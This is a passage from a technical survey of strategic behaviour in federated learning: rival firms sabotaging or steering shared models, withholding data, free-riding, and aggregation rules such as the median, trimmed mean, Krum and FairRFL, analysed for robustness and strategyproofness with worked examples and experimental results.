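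When only a few clients deviate, the guarantee holds, but some error remains. In the Byzantine analysis, this error floor is a loss that honest clients have to accept. A competitor that keeps a cleaner private model leaves the loss to its rivals and profits from the difference. Dorner and colleagues therefore describe robust methods as able to "reduce but not eliminate" the effect of manipulation, and try to remove the motive for it instead.

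In other respects the Byzantine model is too pessimistic about competitors. It assumes that attackers coordinate perfectly and have nothing to lose. The error it predicts for a fixed share of attackers doesn't shrink as more clients join, which would suggest that rivals often gain little from large collaborations. Competitors who act separately and limit their distortions can gain considerably more from collaborating than the model implies.

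### What a cap on distortion achieves

In the game with ten insurers and plain averaging, each insurer always had a reason to add more noise, because doing so hurt its rivals a little more. Real firms would probably stop somewhere, since an update many times further from the truth than a typical honest one invites suspicion. Dorner and colleagues therefore also analysed a version in which clients can add random noise only up to some level A and cannot deliberately shift their updates in one direction.

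The bounded game does have an equilibrium, in which every firm adds as much noise as the cap allows, because doing so still has no downside for it.

Let e again be the squared error of a firm that uses only its own data. In units where e = 1, the weight that each of N firms gives to its own data in equilibrium, and the error it ends up with, are

β = A² / (N + A²)

error = (1 + A²) / (N + A²)

For ten firms, this gives the following results.

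| Cap on noise | Weight on own data | Error of each firm | Share of the benefit of collaboration that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all honest) | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 9% |
| None | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

With a cap of 1, a firm can add about as much noise as its update already contains from sampling, and the firms lose less than a tenth of what they could have gained from one another. With a cap of 5, they lose most of that gain, although each still does better than it would alone.

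Adding firms also reduces the error, unlike in the Byzantine case. With a cap of 5, the error is 0.74 for ten firms, 0.21 for a hundred and 0.025 for a thousand. Independent noise averages out across firms just as sampling error does, so the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/N. If the firms could instead all shift their updates in the same direction, the shifts would not cancel however many firms took part.

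Even a tight cap does not reduce the motive for sabotage. All ten firms still distort as much as the cap allows, and each would distort more if the cap rose.

A cap is also hard to enforce with the rules described so far. Most of them judge an update by comparing it with the others in the same round, so the limit loosens as the firms distort their updates more. If one insurer adds noise of level 5 while the other nine are honest and typically off by 1, its update stands out. If all ten add noise of level 5, their updates are typically off by about 5.1 and none looks unusual. A firm could then add even more noise without attracting attention.

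A fixed cap needs a reference that the competitors cannot influence. In FLTrust, a defence that Zhang and Ye describe, the server computes its own gradient on a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to updates that point in other directions. FLTrust doesn't require an honest majority, but someone has to supply the trusted data, and rival firms have reason to suspect data that one of them supplies.

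### The median in a handwriting test

Dorner and colleagues also tried median aggregation in their handwriting test, in which a third of the writers added noise to their updates. In each of 10,650 steps, the server received updates from three writers chosen at random from 3,597 and combined them using either the average or the coordinate-wise median.

The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise on the final loss. But the noisy writers could do as much damage as before by adding more, so they still had an incentive to add noise. (It took penalties, which also worked in combination with the median, to remove this incentive.)

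Sampling only three writers at a time probably explains much of this result. If one of the three is noisy, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the two honest values, however large the noise. If two or three are noisy, the median has no such limit. When a third of all writers are noisy, about 26 per cent of steps sample at least two of them, and in those steps more noise does more harm.

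The test is therefore weak evidence about three known banks, exactly one of which cheats in every round. It is more relevant to a group in which most clients sometimes cheat. The results at high noise are also less reliable, because at least one of the ten training runs with averaging regularly broke down numerically once the noise exceeded level 6.

### A selfish minority

The case for robust rules is strongest when the competitors are a minority. Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested this case in federated learning without a server, where each client keeps its own model, sends it to all the others and combines the models it receives. Banks or hospitals might choose this arrangement if they can't agree on a server they all trust.

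In SelfishAttack, fewer than a third of the clients are selfish, and they work together. They want their models to be more accurate than if they had trained only with one another, and more accurate than the other clients' models. They send true models to one another and false ones to everybody else.

The two aims conflict because if the selfish clients ruin the others' models, the others have nothing useful to send back. The selfish clients therefore compromise by sending false messages that keep each recipient's model close to the one it just trained on its own data, but move it away from the model the honest clients would have produced together. They behave honestly at first and start the attack only when their own training loss has nearly stopped improving.

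The experiments had 20 clients, six of them selfish. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (photographs), FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Sent140 (tweets, classified as positive or negative). The table gives accuracy in per cent. Because of rounding, the gaps can differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset and rule | All clients, no attack | Selfish clients | Other clients | Gap |
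|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 62.7 | 47.5 | 32.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 64.4 | 54.3 | 42.5 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 64.4 | 59.7 | 48.4 | 11.3 |
| FEMNIST, average | 79.0 | 69.7 | 57.5 | 12.3 |
| FEMNIST, median | 79.1 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 12.8 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.7 | 4.5 |
| Sent140, average | 79.1 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 15.2 |
| Sent140, median | 82.4 | 80.4 | 68.3 | 12.1 |
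| Sent140, trimmed mean | 78.8 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 8.5 |

The selfish clients led by at least 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with all three rules. Of the three, the trimmed mean gave them the smallest lead on every dataset, but the test favoured it because the number of values trimmed at each end equalled the number of selfish clients. More elaborate rules were not consistently better. On CIFAR-10, the lead was 18.9 points with Krum, 10.5 and 11.8 with two rules that try to detect bad models, and 6.9 with a serverless version of FLTrust in which each client uses its own model as the reference.

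These results are consistent with the theorems about robust rules. The number of selfish clients was within the limits that the median and the trimmed mean can tolerate, and both rules kept the other clients' models from becoming useless. But an error within the theorems' bounds can still be large enough to give one group of firms a considerable advantage over another.

Robust rules also protected the attackers. Training without the other 14 clients, the six selfish clients reached 50.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, 75.5 on FEMNIST and 75.1 on Sent140. They got better models on all three datasets when they attacked a federation that used the median or the trimmed mean. With plain averaging, they did worse on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST than they had on their own, because the attack damaged the other clients' models too badly for the attackers to benefit from them.

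This also explains why ordinary sabotage gained the attackers so little. When they sent random vectors or used an older attack meant only to cause damage, their lead over the other clients was at most 1.6 points with the median or the trimmed mean. In one test, they used the older attack and ignored the other clients' models when updating their own. Their lead rose to 10.0 points, but their accuracy was 54.0 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent under SelfishAttack.

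The attackers did even better by limiting the damage. With the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on harming the others raised the gap from 6.2 to 11.3 points, but increasing the weight further shrank the gap because the others' models became less useful. Unlike a Byzantine client, a self-interested client therefore has some reason for restraint even if nobody punishes it.

### Whether the attack pays

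The attackers usually lost accuracy too, so a lead over rivals was not necessarily a gain. With the median on CIFAR-10, each selfish client lost 10 points compared with honest training, and each of the others lost 22. That result benefits a firm only if it values a one-point drop in its rivals' accuracy at least roughly half as much as a point of its own. With the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, the attackers lost only 0.3 points and the others lost 4.8, so even a mildly competitive firm might be tempted. In two of the nine cases, both on Sent140, the attackers got better models than they would have without any attack.

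When the honest clients trained as a separate group of 14, without the selfish ones, they reached accuracies of 57.8, 78.4 and 79.1 per cent on the three datasets, higher than they achieved under attack with any of the three rules. They could therefore credibly threaten to expel the selfish clients, provided they could identify them. If each honest client had trained alone, they would have done worse than by staying, with average accuracies of 30.7, 54.5 and 63.7 per cent.

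This attack is easier without a server, because a selfish client can send a different false model to each recipient and sees every honest client's model before composing its own messages. Jia and colleagues suggest using cryptography to force each client to send the same model to everybody. They expect this to weaken the attack but not stop it, since a client could still send one false model to all. They also suggest trusted hardware that can prove a model came from genuine training. This would prevent clients from sending invented models, but not from training on deliberately altered data.

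### Sabotage with a server

When a server sends all clients the same model, attackers need another way to get a better one. In *FedThief*, Zhang and Ye have the attackers send false updates to the server and pool their true updates among themselves to train a private model. Each attacker also keeps a copy of the shared model and a third model that tracks the effect of its own false updates. The attacker then combines the predictions of all three models, using the weights that work best on its held-out data. The combined predictions also help train the private model.

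The attackers don't need to know the aggregation rule or see anyone else's updates. Zhang and Ye generated the false updates with three existing attacks, including Baruch and colleagues' attack, which uses small coordinated deviations. The experiments had 50 clients with the same kind of data, so the attackers gained no advantage from differences between clients' data. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the small-deviation attack.

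| Rule | Shared model, no attack | Shared model, 20% attackers | Attackers' model | Shared model, 40% attackers | Attackers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 61.3 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| Median | 55.3 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 31.6 | 51.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 56.2 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 30.1 | 51.8 |
| Bulyan | 59.4 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 16.2 | 51.6 |

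Attackers led by 1.5 to 4.3 points when they made up 20 per cent of clients, and by 11 to 35 points when they made up 40 per cent. We can't infer much about Bulyan from its collapse, because it needs at least 83 clients to tolerate 20 attackers. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were within their limits at 40 per cent, yet all three produced worse shared models than plain averaging. The attackers' small deviations lie within the normal spread of honest updates, so these rules can't filter them out.

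The attackers' own models were worse than the honest federation's in every row. Under median aggregation with 20 per cent attackers, the attackers lost 4.4 points and the others lost 5.8. That trade would make sense only for a firm that cares almost as much about harming its rivals as about its own model. With 40 per cent attackers, the attackers lost 3.6 points and the others lost 23.6, so sabotage is much more attractive to a large coalition than to a small one.

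The large coalition led mostly because it damaged the others' models. In a separate test, a private model trained only on the attackers' pooled data reached 50.2 per cent when they made up 40 per cent of the clients. The models in the last column of the table beat that by less than 2.1 points. The attackers could have had nearly the same model by leaving the federation, but their rivals would then have had a good one too.

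A less destructive attack left the attackers a more useful shared model to learn from. When they made up a fifth of the clients and used another of the three attacks against plain averaging, they reached 57.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.3 per cent from their private data alone. The shared model reached 54.9 per cent. As with SelfishAttack, the attackers do best when they damage the shared model only moderately.

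On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, sabotage made little difference when a fifth of the clients attacked. The attackers' models were between 0.4 points less accurate and 0.3 points more accurate than the shared model. Almost any model does well on this task, so competitors have little room to outperform each other.

### Later defences

Zhang and Ye conclude that servers need aggregation rules designed for attackers who pursue their own benefit. Most later defences are still designed for attackers who want to cause damage. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) proposes BALANCE, a method for federations without a server, in which each client judges the models it receives by how similar they are to its own. This approach has some promise, because the serverless version of FLTrust also compares incoming models with the client's own, and it gave the smallest gap on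 CIFAR-10 in the experiments with SelfishAttack. But SelfishAttack is designed to keep each victim's model close to the one the victim has just trained, and a similarity comparison is least likely to detect such small differences.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) lists biasing the shared model in the attackers' favour as one possible aim of an attack. It presents a new attack that none of the existing defences it tested could reliably detect, and a method for identifying the attackers and repairing the model. The repair raised accuracy from about 9 per cent to 90 per cent, using at most a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain from scratch.

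A repair like this can undo sabotage by a few clients after the server has found them, which limits how long they benefit. It is less useful in a federation of nine insurers who all misreport, because removing every dishonest client would leave nobody to train the model.

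## Pulling the shared model toward one's own data

A client can misreport its update without wishing anybody harm. A hospital with mostly elderly patients, for example, may steer the shared model, pulling it toward what suits those patients. Unlike a competitor with a cleaner private copy, a steering client has to use the shared model, so adding noise would only hurt the client. Instead, it exaggerates its update in the direction that favors its own data.

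### An example with four clients

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) illustrates steering with four clients that train a model with one parameter, x. Each client's loss is quadratic in x, with a different minimum. The table omits the losses' additive constants, which average 1.5 and do not affect the gradients.

| Client | Loss | Value it wants | Change in its loss when client 1 triples its gradient |
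|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | 0 | −0.68 |
| 2 | (x − 1)² | 1 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 3(x − 2)² | 2 | +1.70 |
| 4 | (x − ½)² | 0.5 | −0.37 |

If all clients are honest, the average gradient is (12x − 15)/4, and training stops where this is zero, at x = 1.25. Client 1 prefers a lower value. If it multiplies its gradient by three in every round, the average becomes (16x − 15)/4 and training stops at 0.94. Clients 2 and 4 also benefit, but client 3 loses more than the other three gain together, and the average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62.

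Client 1 could go further by multiplying its gradient by ten, which would bring the model down to 0.5. Larger factors would bring it as close to zero as client 1 likes. But client 3 can do the same in the other direction. If both triple their gradients, the model ends up at 1.39, which is worse for client 1 than the honest result.

### How much exaggeration pays

In this example, client 1 knows exactly which model it wants. Real clients have limited data and need the other clients' contributions to reduce their sampling error, which limits how far they want to pull the shared model toward their own data.

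Suppose N hospitals estimate an average recovery time, and hospital A wants the figure for its own patients. Let e be the squared error of an estimate from one hospital's data alone, and let δ be the gap between the true average for A's patients and the true average at the other hospitals. Multiplying its gradient by γ gives A a weight of w = γ/(γ + N − 1) in the result, whose squared error for A's purposes is

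w²·e + (1 − w)²·(e/(N − 1) + δ²)

If the others are honest, this is smallest when

γ = 1 + (N − 1)·δ²/e

If the patients do not differ, the best factor γ is 1 and A does best by being honest. With ten hospitals and e = 1, γ is 3.25 for a gap of 0.5 and 37 for a gap of 2. If every hospital had ten times as much data, e would fall to 0.1 and γ for a gap of 0.5 would rise to 23.5. More data reduces the error from honest sampling but gives A more reason to steer the model, because A then depends less on the other hospitals.

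*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for FedAvg. It shows that a client that multiplies its gradients by a constant factor makes the federation solve a different problem, one that gives that client's data more weight. Clients with large, unusual datasets can benefit from a large factor. The paper also notes that honest participation is the special case where the factor is 1, and that training alone corresponds to a very large factor, which in effect ignores everyone else's data. A client that can choose its factor therefore has more options than one that can only join or leave.

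When every client can scale its gradient, the exaggerations do not simply cancel out. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* analyses a game in which each client wants to estimate its own mean and can choose how much to scale its gradient. In the Nash equilibrium with many clients, they scale their gradients up on average, so their contributions are biased estimates of their true means.

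A hospital has less reason to steer if it can adapt the shared model to its own patients afterwards. In the recovery-time example, A could send an honest update and then privately combine the result with its own estimate. Steering matters most when all clients must use the same model, for instance because a regulator has approved only one version.

### The same example with a median

Suppose the server uses the median of the four gradients instead of their average. The results below come from applying the median to the four losses above, not from the paper that introduced those losses.

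| Aggregation rule | Behaviour | Final x | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All honest | 1.25 | 2.47 |
| Average | Client 1 triples its gradient | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| Median, midpoint of the middle two | All honest | 0.75 | 2.84 |
| Median, midpoint of the middle two | Client 4 reports a large positive gradient | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| Median, lower of the middle two | All honest | 1.00 | 2.56 |

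Client 1's exaggeration no longer has an effect. Its gradient is already the highest of the four near the point where training stops, so raising it does not change the middle two. But the honest result under the median is worse for the group than the manipulated result under the average. Client 3's loss is three times as steep as the others', so the average gives it more weight, while the median does not depend on how far its gradient lies from the middle. Client 1 also gets a better model from the median than it got by cheating under the average, since 0.75 is closer to zero than 0.94.

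Client 4 can exploit the midpoint convention because its gradient is one of the middle two, so changing it moves the midpoint. If client 4 reports a large positive number in every round, clients 1 and 2 become the middle pair and the model settles at 0.5, the value client 4 wants.

The server can prevent this by taking the lower of the two middle gradients. The model then settles at 1.0. Client 4 cannot bring the model down by reporting a higher gradient, because this does not affect the lower of the two, and reporting a much lower one would move the model up. No other client can gain by misreporting either. The average loss is 2.56, slightly lower than under the manipulated average but higher than under an honest one.

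The improvement from 0.75 to 1.0 is luck, because the server has to choose whether to always take the higher or the lower of the two middle gradients before it knows which will suit the clients better. Always taking the higher one would be just as hard to manipulate, but the model would settle at 0.5, with an average loss of 3.31.

### When honesty is always the best report

Strategyproofness requires that no client can bring the output closer to its own ideal by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is stronger than requiring honesty to be a Nash equilibrium, because a client does not need to guess what the others will do.

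The median of an odd number of values meets this requirement, because a client can move it only by reporting a value on the other side of it, which pushes the result away from the client's ideal. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) points out that with an even number, the convention of taking the midpoint of the middle two values fails even for two clients. If one client wants 0 and the other reports 1, the first can report −1 and get 0. An old remedy is to add a fictitious client so that the total is odd. Taking the lower of the middle two values is the same as adding a client that always reports minus infinity.

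The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof too, if clients measure closeness by straight-line distance. The squared distance to a client's ideal is a sum with one term per parameter, and the client cannot reduce any of these terms by misreporting.

A group of clients can do better, however. Suppose three clients have the ideals (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each ideal. If clients 1 and 2 both report (½, ½, 0) instead, the median moves to (½, ½, 0), which is 0.71 from each of their ideals and 1.22 from client 3's. This agreement would be hard to keep without a contract, because client 1 gains by breaking it. If client 1 reports its true ideal while client 2 still reports (½, ½, 0), the median is (½, 0, 0), which is 0.5 from client 1's ideal.

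### The geometric median

A client can gain by changing the direction in which it pulls the geometric median, although sending a more extreme update doesn't make the pull stronger.

Suppose client 1 wants (0, 2), client 2 reports (0, 0), and client 3's report is extremely far away along the first axis. The three pulls balance only when they are at 120 degrees to one another. With honest reports, this happens at about (0.58, 1.00), which is 1.15 from client 1's ideal. If client 1 claims to want (0, 3), the balance point moves to about (0.87, 1.50), which is only 1 from its true ideal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this geometry to show that a client can reduce its distance from its ideal by a factor of up to about 1.15.

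They also prove that a client can gain by an arbitrarily large factor if the other clients' updates lie almost along a line and its own ideal is in just the right place. The client does this by reporting an update closer to that line than its ideal is. If many clients did this, the reports would become more concentrated along the line, which would give clients a stronger reason to keep misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this cycle could lead clients to ignore every direction except the one they disagree about most.

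When there are many clients and their updates come from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, there is a bound on how much a client can gain by pulling the model toward its own data. The bound depends on how unevenly the updates spread in different directions. If they spread equally in all directions, the possible gain approaches zero as the number of clients grows. This result is of little use to a group of five banks, and even for a large group of phones the bound may be loose if some parameters vary much more than others.

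A partial remedy is to rescale the parameters before computing the geometric median and undo the scaling afterwards, so that clients have less influence in the directions they disagree about most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the right scaling would remove the incentive to misreport in the limit of many clients, but they leave open whether it always exists and how to find it.

### Which robust rules qualify

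For two dimensions, it has been clear since the 1980s that strategyproof rules are closely related to the coordinate-wise median. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, collect these earlier results. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends the characterisation to any number of dimensions. Jia considers rules for at least three clients with four properties that an aggregation rule would normally have:

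- It does not matter which client sent which update.
- If all clients send the same update, the rule returns it.
- If every update shifts by the same vector, so does the output.
- One client cannot move the output arbitrarily far while the other updates stay fixed.

Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it uses a fixed set of axes and, along each axis, always returns the value with the same rank, such as the third lowest. The rank may differ between axes but can't be the lowest or the highest. The axes don't have to be the model's parameters, because rotating them does not change any distances. The paper appeared only in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its long proof.

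This result rules out most of the robust rules in use. The trimmed mean has the four properties but averages several values, so it is not strategyproof unless it trims all but one. The geometric median also has them, but it isn't a ranking rule in two or more dimensions, so it isn't strategyproof there. The plain average fails more obviously, because one client can move it anywhere.

Krum breaks ties by client number, so it doesn't quite have the first property. But Jia also proves that if a strategyproof rule returns the same update whenever all clients submit it, the rule must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the updates never makes the output jump. Krum returns a unanimous update, but its output can jump, as the seven-client example showed, so it isn't strategyproof.

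In a small example that illustrates these conclusions, five clients report 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 for one parameter. The server assumes that one of them may be Byzantine, and the client that wants 2 considers lying.

| Rule | Honest result | A profitable lie | Result after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.40 | −5 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.67 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Krum | 5.00 | 3.5 | 4.00 |
| Median | 4.00 | None | |

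With the trimmed mean, the client lies so that the server averages a 0 instead of the client's 2. With Krum, the client moves its report toward the others so that 4 has closer neighbours than 5. This lie is in the opposite direction from the one it uses against the average, so a server can't detect steering just by looking for exaggerated reports.

If a rule must also keep its output within the range of the honest values when f clients are Byzantine, the ranks must lie between f + 1 and N − f. When N is odd and f is as large as possible, only the median's rank remains.

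A strategyproof rule may produce a result that serves the group badly. Goel and Hann-Caruthers report that, on a line, the median guarantees a total squared distance of at most twice the minimum, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less. The average minimises this total, but only if clients report honestly. For the sum of unsquared distances, the coordinate-wise median is never more than about 55 per cent above the minimum, in any number of dimensions. Jia proves that no strategyproof rule offers a better guarantee that holds for every number of clients and parameters.

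### What strategyproofness leaves out

These theorems assume that each client wants the output to be close to its own ideal. This assumption fails for a competitor, so the ninth insurer in the earlier example could gain by sabotaging a median.

The assumption is also doubtful for some clients without rivals. A hospital with few patients has a noisy update, so it would prefer the output to combine its update with the others' rather than equal its own. It can't work out the best combination without knowing how the other hospitals' patients differ from its own.

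The theorems also cover only a single aggregation, while training involves many. With one parameter and bowl-shaped losses, this doesn't change where the model settles, because the median gradient is zero exactly at the median of the values the clients want. But when there are several parameters, a client can lie about one to influence another.

Suppose three clients train a model with two parameters, x and y, and the server uses the coordinate-wise median of their gradients.

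| Client | Loss | Gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x − 1)² + 9y² | (0, 18) |
| 2 | x² + (y − x)² | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (x − 2)² + (y − 2)² | (−2, −2) |

If all three are honest, the model settles at (1, 1), where both medians are zero. At that point client 1 has its preferred value of x, but it cares much more about getting y to zero. Client 2 wants y to be close to x. Client 1 therefore reports a large positive gradient for x in every round, which pushes x down. Client 2's honest gradient then pulls y down, and the model settles at (0, 0). Client 1's loss falls from 9 to 1.

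In any single round, client 1's lie either leaves the median gradient unchanged or moves it further from client 1's true gradient. Client 1 still benefits because the lie changes the gradients that client 2 reports later. Parameters in a neural network often depend on one another in this way, so using a strategyproof rule in every round does not make the whole training process strategyproof. However, finding a lie that helps may be much harder in a model with millions of parameters than in this example, and a client would need to predict how the others will react.

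### A robust rule designed for steering

In *FairRFL*, Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead look for a practical defence against "selfish" clients, which steer the model toward their own data. They argue that the server shouldn't discard these clients' updates. A hospital that exaggerates its update may be the only one with a certain kind of patient, and without that update the model would do badly on similar patients elsewhere. FairRFL therefore tries to reconstruct the update the client would have sent if it had been honest.

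The selfish client in their model cannot see the other updates, so it estimates their average from how the shared model changed in earlier rounds. Let ḡ be this estimate and g the client's true update. The client then sends

m = N·φ·(g − ḡ) + ḡ

If the estimate is right and the other clients are honest, the server's average is φ·g + (1 − φ)·ḡ, so φ is the client's share of the result. An honest client has φ = 1/N, and a client with φ = 1 replaces the shared update with its own.

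In an example with five clients and two parameters, the honest clients send (0.95, 0.55), (−0.20, 0.90), (−0.60, 0.55) and (−1.20, 0.10). The selfish client's true update is (0.40, 0.90), but with φ = 0.5 it sends about (1.39, 1.46). FairRFL handles this in the following steps:

1. The server computes the length of every update. The median length is 1.10, and the selfish update has a length of 2.02.
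2. It measures how much the lengths typically differ from their median, and flags any update that is too long by more than 2.5 times this amount. The threshold here is 1.75, so it flags only the selfish client.
3. It blends the flagged update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates until the result has about the median length. This gives (0.52, 0.96), close to the true (0.40, 0.90).
4. It averages the reconstructed update with the other four, and gets (−0.11, 0.61). The honest average would have been (−0.13, 0.60), and without the defence the result would have been (0.07, 0.71).

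FairRFL's second component gives more weight to clients with high losses so that accuracy varies less between clients. The clients report these losses themselves, so this component relies partly on their honesty.

In the experiments, 50 clients each held images or motion-sensor data from only two classes. Under plain averaging, a single selfish client could raise the model's accuracy on its own data by up to 39 per cent and more than quadruple the variance in accuracy between clients. The effect was strongest in the last third of training and negligible when all clients had the same kind of data. FairRFL caught all the selfish clients but also flagged some honest ones. It kept the accuracy of both groups nearly the same however strongly the selfish clients exaggerated. The plain median did poorly even without any selfish clients, presumably because few clients held any given class.

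When 15 of the 50 clients were selfish and the server used plain averaging, the selfish clients interfered with one another. None gained much, and average accuracy fell as they exaggerated more, to 19 per cent in the worst case. Augello and colleagues explain this with the five-client example. If the client that sends (−0.60, 0.55) also becomes selfish, each of the two selfish clients misjudges what the rest will send and tries to cancel the other's influence. The average eventually settles 0.57 away from one client's true update and 1.03 away from the other's, compared with 0.47 and 0.61 if both had been honest.

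The defence works only if steering makes a client's update unusually long. Augello and colleagues argue that it always does, but they assume that the selfish client's true update is about as long as the others'. A client that is already satisfied with the model may want it to move less. Suppose that, for one parameter, four clients send 1 and the fifth has a true update of 0.2. If the fifth sends −0.6 instead, the average falls from 0.84 to 0.68, but the server does not flag the update because it is shorter than all the others. Honest updates can also be longer than manipulated ones. When client 1 triples its gradient in the four-client example and the model settles at 0.94, client 3's honest gradient is still the longest.

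A selfish client can also avoid detection by exaggerating less. In the five-client example, it could raise its share of the result from 20 to about 42 per cent and stay just below the threshold. Even if the server catches it, the client loses nothing, because the average after reconstruction is 0.58 from its true update, slightly closer than the 0.61 if it had been honest. FairRFL can greatly reduce the damage from steering, but a client still has no reason not to try unless steering carries a penalty, such as a payment that rises with the size of its update.

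## Withholding data, free-riding and staying out

A client can weaken the shared model by computing an honest update on only part of its data, pretending to train, or refusing to join. Robust rules target updates that lie far from the others, so they offer little protection against these behaviors.

### An honest update from a quarter of the data

Suppose each of ten insurers holds 100 past claims, but insurer A computes its update from only 25 of them. If a single claim has variance σ², A's update has variance σ²/25, four times the σ²/100 of the others. Taking σ²/100 as one unit of squared error, the average of the ten updates has an error of (9 + 4)/100 = 0.13, instead of the 0.10 it would have if A used all its claims.

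A still has the other 75 claims. When the average comes back, A replaces the update it sent with one based on all its claims and gets an estimate with an error of 0.10. Its rivals can't do this, and for them the effect is the same as if A had added noise of level 1.7.

A small insurer that really has only 25 claims would send an update with the same probability distribution as A's, so any test would reject both equally often, whatever distances it measures. If A uses the same 25 claims in every round, observing more rounds doesn't help tell them apart either.

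In a large model, the server can often tell that an update is noisy, because an update from 25 samples typically lies twice as far from the true gradient as one from 100. But it can't tell whether the client withheld data or simply has little, because honest clients often hold datasets that differ in size by more than a factor of four. In the medical datasets that *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* uses, four hospitals each have between 30 and 199 heart patients for training, and six centres each have between 351 and 9,930 skin images.

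The server could ask clients how much data they used and weight their updates accordingly. If A admits to using 25 claims, the weighted average has an error of 0.108, so A does little harm. If A says it used 100, the error stays at 0.13. Counting the records wouldn't expose the lie, because A can include each of its 25 claims four times without changing its average. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a client that duplicates a very small dataset. Its scores, computed from the updates, identified one such client among five with high accuracy from the middle of training onwards. But an honest client with equally little data would presumably score badly too.

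### Free-riding

Free-riding is the extreme form of withholding data. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) defines free-riders as participants who want a well-trained model without contributing any data. Some have nothing to contribute, while others have data and computing power but hold them back. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls this second group selfish free-riders.

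A free-rider still has to send something. If it returns the model it received, its update is zero, which a check on the update's length would catch. It can instead send the difference between the last two shared models, which is the previous round's aggregate. If the server averages ten updates, clients draw fresh samples each round and the gradient has barely changed, this copy has only a tenth of an honest update's noise variance. Its squared distance from an honest update is then about 1.1 times the honest update's noise variance, compared with about 2 times between two honest updates, so a distance test would rate the free-rider as more typical than the honest clients.

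If one client in ten free-rides, the group loses about a tenth of its data, and *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* notes that training usually still converges. Problems begin when many clients free-ride.

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) analyses clients that have to pay for each sample they contribute but are not rivals. In its central example, two clinics both need to recognise two conditions. At clinic A, 98 per cent of patients have the first condition and 2 per cent the second, and at clinic B the proportions are reversed. If each clinic labels one randomly chosen record, there is a 96 per cent chance that they cover both conditions. If clinic B contributes nothing, clinic A has to label 149 records to be 95 per cent sure of covering both. This is a Nash equilibrium, because A would fall short of 95 per cent with fewer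 records and B already gets the coverage it needs without contributing.

The clinics also have an equilibrium in which each labels only one record. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the equilibrium with the least labeling requires more of it than full cooperation does, and that there is no limit to how many times more.

If labelling were free, these clinics would have no reason to withhold data, but a competitor still would. When insurer A withholds 75 claims, its own error stays at 0.10 while its rivals' error rises to 0.13, so A gains even if contributing costs nothing. An insurer that served a different market would gain only what it saved in costs by withholding the same claims.

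Clients can use privacy as a cover for withholding data. They may legitimately add noise to their updates so that nobody can reconstruct personal data from them. Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, point out that each client would prefer to protect its own privacy while the others sacrifice theirs. They assume that clients won't lie about how much noise they add, because too much noise makes the shared model worse, but a competitor may want to make it worse.

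### Keeping market shares stable

A firm that expects to lose customers to its partners may not join. In *MarS-FL*, Wu and Yu (2021) ask when competitors could train together without any of them losing more than a tolerated share of the market.

Suppose banks A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market with 100 customers. During training, 80 customers stay loyal to their bank, 2 leave the market, 18 reconsider their choice and another 10 arrive. The market then has 108 customers, of whom 28 are undecided. In the market model, each bank attracts undecided customers in proportion to its own model's share of the total improvement in all the banks' models.

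Bank A keeps 40 loyal customers and needs 54 to maintain its share, so it must win 14 of the 28 undecided customers. To do that, it needs half of the total improvement. If all three banks improve equally, A wins only a third of the undecided customers and its share falls to 45.7 per cent. If A already had a good model and gets only a tenth of the improvement, its share falls to 39.6 per cent.

If each bank is willing to lose up to two percentage points, the requirements are lower. Bank A needs at least 42 per cent of the improvement, B needs 22 and C needs 12. These add up to about 77 per cent, which leaves about 23 per cent to divide freely. Wu and Yu call this margin the market's friendliness to federated learning, and find it to be positive in a wide range of simulated markets.

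That finding is weaker than it sounds. Their formulas imply that the minimum shares can add up to more than 100 per cent only if the market is shrinking, so in principle an acceptable division nearly always exists. But it is hard to achieve, because ordinary federated learning gives everyone the same model, which tends to help the firm with the worst model most. Bank A would probably get much less than 42 per cent of the improvement unless the server gave the banks different models.

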